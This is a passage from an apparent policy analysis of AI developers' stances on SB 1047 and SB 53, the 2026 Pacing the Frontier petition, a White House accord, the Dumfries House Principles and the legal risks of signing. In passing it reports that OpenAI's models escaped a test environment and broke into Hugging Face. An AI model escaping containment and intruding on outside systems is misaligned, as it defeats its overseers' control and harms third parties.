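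This letter is more informative than most refusals because Amodei named the clauses that bothered him, which Kaplan did not do in his statement on the EU code a year later. Amodei also conceded that the bill was probably worth passing, which is more believable than a blanket complaint because it is awkward for a company to admit while withholding its endorsement.

Anthropic's disagreement with the remaining clauses explains its doubts about the bill but may not explain why it stopped short of endorsing it, since a company that thinks a bill does more good than harm could endorse it and list its reservations. The letter does not establish the reason. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a fight with the rest of the industry, including Google, an Anthropic investor that opposed the bill. It may also have wanted to be free to criticise the law later if the audits went badly.

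OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener that same week. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation, drive talent out of California, and interfere with national security matters that belonged to the federal government. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. If he was right, OpenAI objected to California making the rule at all, and no amendment could have changed its position. OpenAI seems to have been less concerned about the bill's requirements than about other states copying California.

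Others in the industry supported the bill more strongly than their companies did. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, publicly supported it. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

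### SB 53, the bill that Anthropic endorsed

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, before the legislature's final vote, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The table compares the two bills on the points Anthropic raised in 2024.

| Subject | Anthropic's position in 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | Only for having no safety plan, not following it, lying about it, or imminent catastrophe | Civil penalties mostly after harm or an imminent threat; court orders possible earlier | Civil penalties for failing to publish, report or follow the company's own framework, and for false statements |
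| Legal standard | Quality of the plan as a factor in judging reasonable care | Duty of reasonable care, with the plan as a factor | No duty of care |
| State oversight | No new agency | Agency dropped; a board kept within an existing agency | No board; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Outside audits | Concern, in August, about audits as enforcement before harm | Yearly audits from 2026 | None required |
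| Checks on large cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Whistleblowers | Limit to false statements and breaches of the plan | Broad protection, including contractors | Protection mainly for staff who work on serious risks |
| Perjury | Remove | Removed | None |

SB 53 met or dropped nearly everything on the list. It matches the list most closely on enforcement, where it penalises roughly the failures that Anthropic said in July 2024 the state should penalise. It also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. In some respects SB 53 requires more disclosure, since large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

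It is hard to say how much Anthropic influenced this. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on AI policy, and in their June 2025 report they also favoured transparency over detailed rules. Wiener needed a bill Newsom would sign, and he might have written much the same one without Anthropic's input.

The sequence still supports the disagreement explanation. Anthropic named clauses it disliked, held back while some of them remained, and endorsed a later bill on the same subject that omitted them. This is close to the pattern that would best distinguish disagreement from the other explanations, but it spans two bills a year apart, and other things had changed by then. Anthropic noted that SB 53 would formalise what it and several rivals already did, so it would have to change little to comply. It also argued that, without a law, competition might push developers to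 cut back on safety disclosures. Much of the law's value to Anthropic therefore lay in binding its rivals.

Endorsing SB 53 required little of Anthropic, so it doesn't show how much the company would accept for the sake of safety. The bill requires no outside audit and lets each company choose its own thresholds, much like the Seoul commitments. A sceptic could say that Anthropic endorsed the bill because the legislature had removed the strongest provisions. Anthropic could answer that it had said in 2024 which provisions it wanted removed and why.

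OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025, a few weeks after committing to the EU code, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed that code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The precedent effect would then have helped developers, since signing the EU code would also have satisfied California's rules. Meta had opposed SB 1047 but called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

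By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had become more favorable to state laws. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois was moving the country "toward a common baseline". He described the states as aligning with one another while the federal government built a national standard. In 2024, OpenAI had objected to one state acting alone. It could accept the precedent of similar state laws that might become a light national standard, especially as SB 53 had turned out much milder than SB 1047.

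### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development. It concerns the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The signatories warn that this automation could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the government to support international work on the technical tools and institutions that governments would need to control its pace, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

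The number of signatories depends on when somebody counted. A copy of the list from launch day, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, posted online, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were 1,224. The four companies with the most signatories took quite different positions:

| Company | Signatories on launch day | Senior signatories | Position of the company or its chief executive |
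|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive, and several co-founders | The company supported the petition |
| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | The company backed the aim; Sam Altman is not among the leading signatories |
| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind | No company endorsement reported |
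| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI | Mark Zuckerberg publicly disagreed |

Anthropic's workforce was much smaller than Google's or OpenAI's. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the open letter, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Those percentages are rough, but the gap would remain even if they were off by a good deal. No senior figure from xAI, by then part of SpaceX, appears among the leading names.

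Reporters generally described OpenAI and Anthropic as backing the petition in the same way. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported that both companies backed it, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* called both endorsements official. The companies' own statements, which thezvi quotes, differ somewhat. Anthropic wrote, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO". OpenAI wrote that it might at some point become true that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools for doing so. OpenAI was agreeing with the petition's aim, but the quoted passage doesn't mention the petition.

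Meta's chief scientist signed the statement on the same day that Zuckerberg criticized rival developers for their pessimism. According to Semafor, Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should not be "restricted to a few institutions". The statement's website labels the signatories' comments as personal, which makes it easier for senior staff to sign something their company has not adopted.

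### OpenAI's hand in the wording

Altman told reporters in Washington on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), published a few days later, describes the same remarks but attributes the work to OpenAI researchers. OpenAI was a drafter in the sense used for the EU code if it assigned the researchers to the work, but it only employed some of the drafters if they did it in their own time. Altman's willingness to mention the work to reporters suggests that he at least approved of it. There is no comparable account of Anthropic's part in the wording.

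The drafters worded the text to attract signatures. thezvi points out that they asked for preparation instead of immediate action, wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigns had used "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were or whether it was time to act. For example, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who also signed wrote that they were not in favour of stopping.

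Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the drafters had compromised too much to get those signatures. He objected to the phrase about addressing "emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean recent security incidents and a signatory could take to mean human extinction. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice. Drafters of a binding code have less freedom to be ambiguous, since somebody eventually has to decide what the code requires.

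The request required very little of the companies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, objected that the people running these companies "could just stop". The signatories had addressed this objection in the text, writing that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that a developer slowing down on its own would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that developers wanted a neutral party to verify that everyone had slowed. A request for a common rule is a sensible response to this free-riding problem. It is also attractive to a developer that has no intention of slowing down, because signing doesn't oblige it to do anything while the government decides.

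### Altman's missing signature

OpenAI helped with the wording and backed the aim, but Altman was not among the leading signatories, and neither Axios report gives his reason. He did not seem to oppose the idea. He told the reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, and Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development.

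Altman's clearest reservation was about who should decide. According to Axios, he wanted both the tools and the decisions about pacing to belong to the government rather than any one company, so that democratic processes would govern them. That position would answer two common suspicions about developers who call for a slowdown, regulatory capture (established companies shaping the rules to keep out competitors) and collusion (rivals agreeing to compete less). It fits a worry about both, but the reports do not quote him giving either as a reason for withholding his signature.

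Other people raised these concerns directly. The Next Web reported that critics thought large developers were asking for rules that would protect them from newcomers. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote that coordinating a slowdown would bring antitrust problems. Chatbot subscribers did sue four developers that September over their leaders' support for slowing down. A public statement can therefore carry some legal risk, but the suit came too late to influence who signed in July, and the petition asked for government action, not for an agreement among companies.

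Amodei, who did sign, faced the accusation of capture in August. In a dispute with the investors David Sacks and Gavin Baker, he replied that enthusiasm for regulation and hostility to it were both oversimplified, and that a rule's effect depended on its contents. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". SB 53 offers some support for this, since its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue rather than on small newcomers. Such a law could still favour large companies if they can pay for compliance more easily than companies that later grow past the threshold.

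Altman may have thought that a chief executive's signature on an employees' petition would look like a company commitment. The timing was also bad, because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Signing might have looked like contrition, or led people to ask why OpenAI did not stop by itself. These explanations are guesses, but both concern reputation. The petition imposed no duties, so the burden of complying could hardly have mattered.

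Altman's later conduct suggests that he did not disagree with slowing down. On 12 September, he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. By then, each could see the others doing the same, which reduced the risk of looking weak or falling behind.

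State legislators had asked for something more demanding the week before. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), Wiener and four sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois called on developers to set up a pacing framework at once. They wanted the companies to negotiate it jointly and outsiders to be able to verify it, and they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines and the first name on the July petition, had likewise hoped that developers would start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. Such a framework would bring back all the burdens that the petition avoided, since each company would have duties to its rivals and someone would check that it met them.

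### Statements that developers did not help to write

Anthropic's name was missing from another statement that July, a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had rallied support for the letter four days before the pacing petition. Axios lists Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the companies he brought together. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed Anthropic's absence and that it had published its own position three days later. Anthropic wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

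Signing the letter would not have created compliance costs for Anthropic or exposed it to any obvious lawsuit. Anthropic declined because it saw the risks differently, and it stated its disagreement in writing. There is no sign that it helped draft the letter, so this is an ordinary disagreement rather than a refusal to sign something it had helped write. OpenAI signed even though it also sells access to closed models, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why the two companies chose differently.

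The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 drew even less support from developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote and launched it. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the statement.

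Hardly any of the signatories worked for the companies concerned. The Future of Life Institute counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in leadership. It found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The exception among developers was Z.ai of China, whose chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed. Nine months later, more than a thousand employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the pacing petition.

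Part of that difference must come from the wording, because the 2025 statement called for a ban on what these companies were openly trying to build. Timing also matters, because by July 2026 employees had seen AI take over much of their coding and had just learned of the Hugging Face intrusion. The petition also circulated inside the companies with support from senior colleagues, which makes signing safer for a junior employee. The comparison can't separate these influences, but it does show that a lack of legal duties is not enough to make leaders sign, since neither text imposed any.

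### Influence without responsibility for the result

Stopping short of endorsing the bill worked rather well for Anthropic in 2024. It obtained several of the amendments it wanted, told the governor that the bill was probably worth having, and took no responsibility for the clauses it had failed to remove. If the bill had become law and worked badly, Anthropic could have pointed to the warnings in its August letter. After the veto, it could still support a successor without having to explain a change of view.

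OpenAI gained something similar in July 2026 with less effort. People at the company helped choose wording for the petition that its leadership could accept, and its chief scientist signed it. Altman could still discuss the details with the White House as someone who had not joined a campaign. OpenAI could claim to have helped if Washington built pacing tools, or describe the petition as only a statement by employees if it became unpopular.

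Lawmakers benefit less from this arrangement. Wiener weakened SB 1047 partly to meet Anthropic's objections and received a letter that Newsom could read as support or as a list of reasons for caution. There is no good evidence that a full endorsement would have prevented the veto, because Newsom objected to how the bill selected models and Anthropic's letter could not have changed that. Still, a legislator who gives up clauses to win a company's support would do better to ask first which changes would secure a public endorsement. Anthropic nearly answered that question in July 2024, and the bill it endorsed the following year contained almost none of the provisions it had asked Wiener to remove.

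## The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

Between late September and early December 2026, AI developers backed two new texts. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump, including Meta, which had refused to sign any of the EU code, and xAI, which had signed one of its three chapters. Several developers then helped with a set of principles that the Ditchley Foundation launched at Buckingham Palace. Neither text carries a penalty, which may explain the wide support but not why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord after signing the whole EU code, a much more demanding text.

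### Four undertakings and no penalty

The accord of 29 September fits on one page. It goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Accounts by Duball, Rugaber and colleagues and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* together give the four undertakings. Each company will:

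- adopt "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- monitor those controls internally, with staff who have enough authority to do so;
- hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

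Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to. The outside audit is probably the most demanding item. California's SB 53 does not require one, and in 2024 Anthropic had worried about the audits in SB 1047. But under the accord, the company hires the auditor, and the report goes to the company's own board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited audits of this kind and so has a commercial interest in the complaint, but the complaint is fair, because a company can pick a lenient auditor unless somebody sets standards for the job.

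The companies accepted no penalty for breaking the accord and, at first, no timetable for carrying it out. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. His list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that mislead consumers. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted this with the EU, which can fine the same companies.

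Commentators disagreed about how much this matters. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

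### Zuckerberg's draft

Independent experts wrote the EU code, but the accord seems to have come from a developer. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan gives the sequence of events, drawing on Gold and a Politico report. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner for President Xi Jinping of China. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump, and Huang gathered support among the guests.

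Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. All the sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Still, two news organisations got the same story from several people, so its main points are probably right.

Meta therefore fully counts as a drafter, and Nvidia does to a lesser degree. It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI changed any of the wording. They had only about a week between the dinner and the signing to argue over clauses.

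Zuckerberg told reporters that this was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". An accord for the whole industry has to leave out anything that even one large company would refuse. Amodei had called for slower AI development earlier that month, and Altman had backed him, but none of the four undertakings limits the pace of development. Trump promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit it either. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

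Amodei signed anyway, and told reporters that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". A developer can sign a modest text and still demand much stronger rules, so his signature is weak evidence that Anthropic thought the accord sufficient.

### Microsoft and Amazon at the lunch

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both men may have seen Zuckerberg's draft beforehand, but there is no good evidence that either company worked on it or that anyone pressed them to sign, so it is not clear that they declined a commitment they helped draft.

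A company whose lawyers review every public commitment might not be able to sign one within a week. Either company might also have been reluctant to adopt a rival's text. They are less likely to have thought the accord was meant only for companies whose main business is AI models, because Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, signed it.

Microsoft and Amazon also lost little by staying out. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition. Both companies build data centres on a vast scale, and they would benefit from this expansion and from Trump's opposition to federal AI legislation whether or not they signed. In the model, r was close to zero because the government attached no advantage to signing.

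The remaining factor was s, the effect on reputation, which differed between companies. OpenAI had an obvious reason to promise controls against hacking because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. A company under less pressure had less to gain from the same promise.

### Deadlines added after the signing

On 3 December, representatives of the six signatories met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published a timetable that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five items, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House's wording.

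| Deadline | What each company is to do | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will put the technical controls in place | Agreed, but only to announce a plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed" |
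| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", which seems more accurate, since the companies did not sign a new document. The dates appear in a White House statement about what they agreed to, so a company that missed one could say it had kept to the text it signed.

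The deadlines nevertheless make the commitments easier to check. In September, a signatory without an auditor could have said it was still looking. From 1 January 2027, reporters can ask whether it has one, and if it doesn't, it will have missed the deadline.

The timetable covers setup but includes almost nothing about results. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Gao points out that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor are still not fully defined. Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. If the board committee meets in January, it can check that the company has a team, an auditor and a plan, but it will probably be too early to judge whether the controls work.

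Adding deadlines later may also have made them easier to accept. Suppose a company rates the benefit of signing the undated accord at 10 and the burden at 6, and the dates add 7 to the burden. If the September text had included the dates, the company would have declined, because the total burden of 13 would have exceeded the benefit. By December, having already signed, it would weigh only the extra 7 against the embarrassment of being the only signatory to reject a timetable. If it rated that embarrassment at 8, it would accept the dates.

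A developer that expects governments to add terms later will count the likely additions as part of P, the cost of precedent, before it signs anything. If governments often do this, companies may be reluctant to sign even a vague text. The six had fair warning, since the accord itself raised the possibility of turning its steps into law, and Zuckerberg had called it a start.

However, the example may exaggerate the burden. The companies helped set the dates, and they agreed to hire auditors within four weeks. This suggests that they had either already begun looking or expect the first audits to be small.

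### Whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles

The second text began on 17 September 2026, when King Charles met AI leaders, including Huang and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Dumfries House. The Ditchley Foundation says the meeting was held to consider whether a set of principles "could be collectively championed". The foundation then ran confidential discussions until the text was published on 4 December.

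Probably no company signed the Dumfries House Principles. Ditchley's announcement lists no signatories and describes people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as participants who contributed to the principles. As the host, Ditchley would have had good reason to publish the signatures of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic if it had secured them.

The evidence that the companies signed is weaker. LaCasse calls them signatories but also writes that it is unclear how far the principles bind anyone. Reporters may have used "signatories" loosely for the companies that took part. Hassabis spoke in favour of keeping AI under human control, but the remarks LaCasse quotes do not commit Google to the text.

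The evidence indicates only that staff of at least six companies contributed and that OpenAI welcomed the text. The companies cannot have refused to sign if nobody asked them to.

Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, paraphrases the ten principles:

- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- AI must serve people and the environment.
- Caution at the frontier is common sense.
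- Whoever holds power over AI should have to answer for how they use it.
- People must remain accountable for the decisions that matter most.
- The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
- AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
- AI can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

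The text also mentions "potential existential risks", according to ABC News, which is stronger than the language reporters quote from the White House accord. But a developer could follow most of these principles, as it understands them, without changing anything. "Caution at the frontier", for example, is compatible with almost any pace of development. Ditchley says that it did not intend the principles as a regulatory system and that it left questions such as AI's "ultimate form" unresolved.

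John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, set out in Ditchley's announcement what the accountability principle would require of a company that took it seriously. Someone would have to be clearly accountable at every stage of a system's life, from design through use to decommissioning. Engineers would have to test, verify and monitor the system as it changed, and be able to intervene when something went wrong. For a developer, this might mean naming the person who approves each release and the person who watches for harm afterwards, and keeping some means of restricting or withdrawing the model.

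That last requirement would reopen the dispute over open models that the EU code's safety chapter caused for Meta, because a developer cannot withdraw weights it has published. Companies can agree on "accountability" because nobody has turned it into a clause about recalling models. Lazar describes an engineer's view of good practice, which no company has committed to following.

### Meta and xAI across the three texts

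The table compares seven companies on the EU code and the two later texts.

| Company | EU code for general-purpose AI | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Signed | Staff contributed |
| Google | Signed in full | Signed | Staff contributed |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed | Staff contributed; welcomed the text |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | Attended the lunch, did not sign | Staff contributed |
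| Amazon | Signed in full | Attended the lunch, did not sign | Staff contributed |
| Meta | Refused | Drafted and signed | Not named |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed | Not named |

Microsoft and Amazon signed the harder text but not the easier one, so how much commitment a company will tolerate cannot by itself explain which texts it signs.

xAI's choices are consistent with each other. It had already accepted the EU's safety chapter, and the four undertakings in the accord concern safety and say nothing about copyright or about documentation for outsiders. It had no need to change its position to sign.

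Outside evaluation was probably one reason Meta refused to sign the EU code, yet a year later Zuckerberg apparently proposed an accord with outside audits. The two arrangements differ in who controls the results. Under the EU code, independent evaluators test the model itself and can normally publish what they find, and the AI Office receives the company's full safety framework. Under the accord, an auditor chosen by the company reports to a committee of its board. Meta therefore seems willing to accept outside checks that it controls, and it probably objected to the EU code largely because a regulator would supervise it.

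Competitive signaling is also consistent with Meta's decisions to refuse the EU code and sign the accord. The Trump administration had opposed the code and wanted the accord, so both decisions pleased Washington. The explanation is weaker for the EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta signed in July 2026 without any obvious reward from Washington. Plain disagreement can explain all three decisions if it includes disagreement about who should supervise developers.

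The absence of Meta and xAI from Ditchley's list is much weaker evidence. The announcement names six companies and refers to "other major technology companies", which could include either of them. Nothing shows that they declined an invitation.

### Low cost or a powerful host

One possible explanation for the wide support is the usual trade-off between depth and participation: these texts required almost nothing of their backers, so even a little goodwill made backing them worthwhile. Another is that the hosts made it hard to refuse. It is awkward to decline while sitting beside the president and watching competitors sign, particularly when he compares the document to a constitution and signs it himself, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports he did.

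Trump could help or obstruct a developer in many ways, while King Charles could offer only prestige and a setting away from party politics. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the attraction was partly coming to Buckingham Palace and partly Britain's independence from the United States and China. Trump got six signatures and the King apparently got none. This seems to support the second reading, unless Ditchley never asked for signatures, in which case the difference reflects what the hosts wanted and is little evidence of their power.

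Judging by earlier texts, a powerful host seems neither necessary nor sufficient for getting developers to sign. Britain and South Korea had far less power over American developers than Trump did, yet 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused to sign the European Commission's code even though the Commission would later be able to fine it billions of euros. Meta and xAI signed both the Seoul commitments and the accord, which each let a company set its own standards and give no outsider the power to rule that it has broken them.

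The light burden of signing doesn't fully explain the result either, because Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. If signing had carried no burden, the president's goodwill should have been enough to bring them in. Perhaps they worried about making a hurried promise with undefined terms, and the timetable that followed in December suggests that such a worry would have been reasonable. Trump's presence also can't fully explain the result, since both companies' leaders were in the room.

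The president's influence is easier to see in how quickly the accord was signed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord in about a week, while the EU code took more than nine months from its opening meeting to its final text. The White House lunch gave six competitors a fixed date and a common audience, and left them little time to ask for anything another would have refused.

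## What a signature exposes a company to in law

When Meta gave legal uncertainty as a reason for refusing the EU code, it did not say which laws worried it. A signature on a voluntary commitment rarely creates a directly enforceable contract. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at foreign factories sued Wal-Mart over the code of conduct it imposed on its suppliers. A US appeals court ruled that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not promised the workers that it would. The Bangladesh factory-safety accord is an exception because it let unions take clothing brands to binding arbitration, but the AI texts contain nothing similar. A claimant therefore has to use the signature as evidence under some other law.

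### Deceiving consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, but not that the company meant to mislead anyone. A signature gives the FTC a dated, public claim that the company follows certain practices.

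The FTC has used a voluntary code in this way before. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over its tracking of people using Apple's Safari browser. Google belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code required members to disclose how they collected data, and part of the FTC's case was that Google had falsely claimed to follow this code. The agency could fine Google only because of a 2011 settlement in which it had agreed not to misrepresent its part in any compliance programme. For a first offence under section 5, the FTC usually gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can fine the company if it breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order.

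Google's FTC settlement runs until 2031, and Meta is under a similar order. Both companies take on more of this risk by signing a code than a developer with no FTC order would. But Google signed the whole EU code and Meta refused all of it, so fear of the FTC can't explain much of the difference.

*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the FTC sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand in October 2026, asking for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Such a demand is compulsory, like a subpoena, but is not an accusation. Nothing reported about it suggests that the FTC was checking whether Anthropic had kept a commitment it had signed.

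Private citizens can't sue under section 5, but consumer laws in many states let them sue. The best-known case about a company's statements on its own conduct is *Nike v. Kasky*. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of underpaying and mistreating workers, and Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued under the state's laws on false advertising and unfair competition, claiming that parts of this defence were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, in which the US constitution protects even some false statements.

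The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Kasky in 2002. It treated Nike's statements as commercial speech because the company was addressing likely customers about facts of its own business. A state can punish commercial speech that is false or misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled, so no court decided whether its statements were false. The $1.5 million settlement went to a group that monitors working conditions.

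The reasoning applies fairly easily to a developer that announces it has signed a code and describes how it complies. But Kasky sued over Nike's own letters and press releases, so a developer that refuses every code and publishes its own account of its safety work can face the same claim. The claim has been harder to bring in California since 2004, when voters changed the law to require that a private plaintiff has lost money or property. A chatbot subscriber might meet that test, but would have to show that the safety promise influenced the purchase.

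Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company misleads consumers if it breaks a code of conduct it has agreed to follow and three conditions hold. The promise must be firm and verifiable rather than an aspiration, the company must have told customers that it follows the code, and the breach must be likely to affect what an average consumer buys. For infringements across several member states, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those states.

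The EU code for general-purpose AI probably counts as a code of conduct in this sense, though no court has said so. Only signatories can be guilty of breaking it, and they can avoid most of this risk by not mentioning their signatures in marketing, though they would lose some of the reputational gain. The promises outsiders can most easily verify, such as obeying robots.txt, are also mostly about other people's rights, and a consumer choosing a chatbot may not care about them.

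### Misleading investors

Investors who sue for fraud under US securities law must show that a company made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or was reckless about it, and caused them a loss. A signed commitment gives them a specific statement to point to. Proving that statement false is harder, because most of what developers sign concerns the future. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks would have been false when made only if the company did not intend to keep it.

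Courts have been reluctant to treat codes of conduct as statements of fact. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued, claiming the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code described what the company hoped for from its staff and did not guarantee their compliance.

Statements about a safety record carry more legal risk than promises do. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people. Investors claimed that Massey had misled them about how safe its mines were, a judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. A developer therefore takes on more risk when it reports each year that it has run the promised tests than when it promises to run them. Signing leads to such reports, but many developers would write them without signing.

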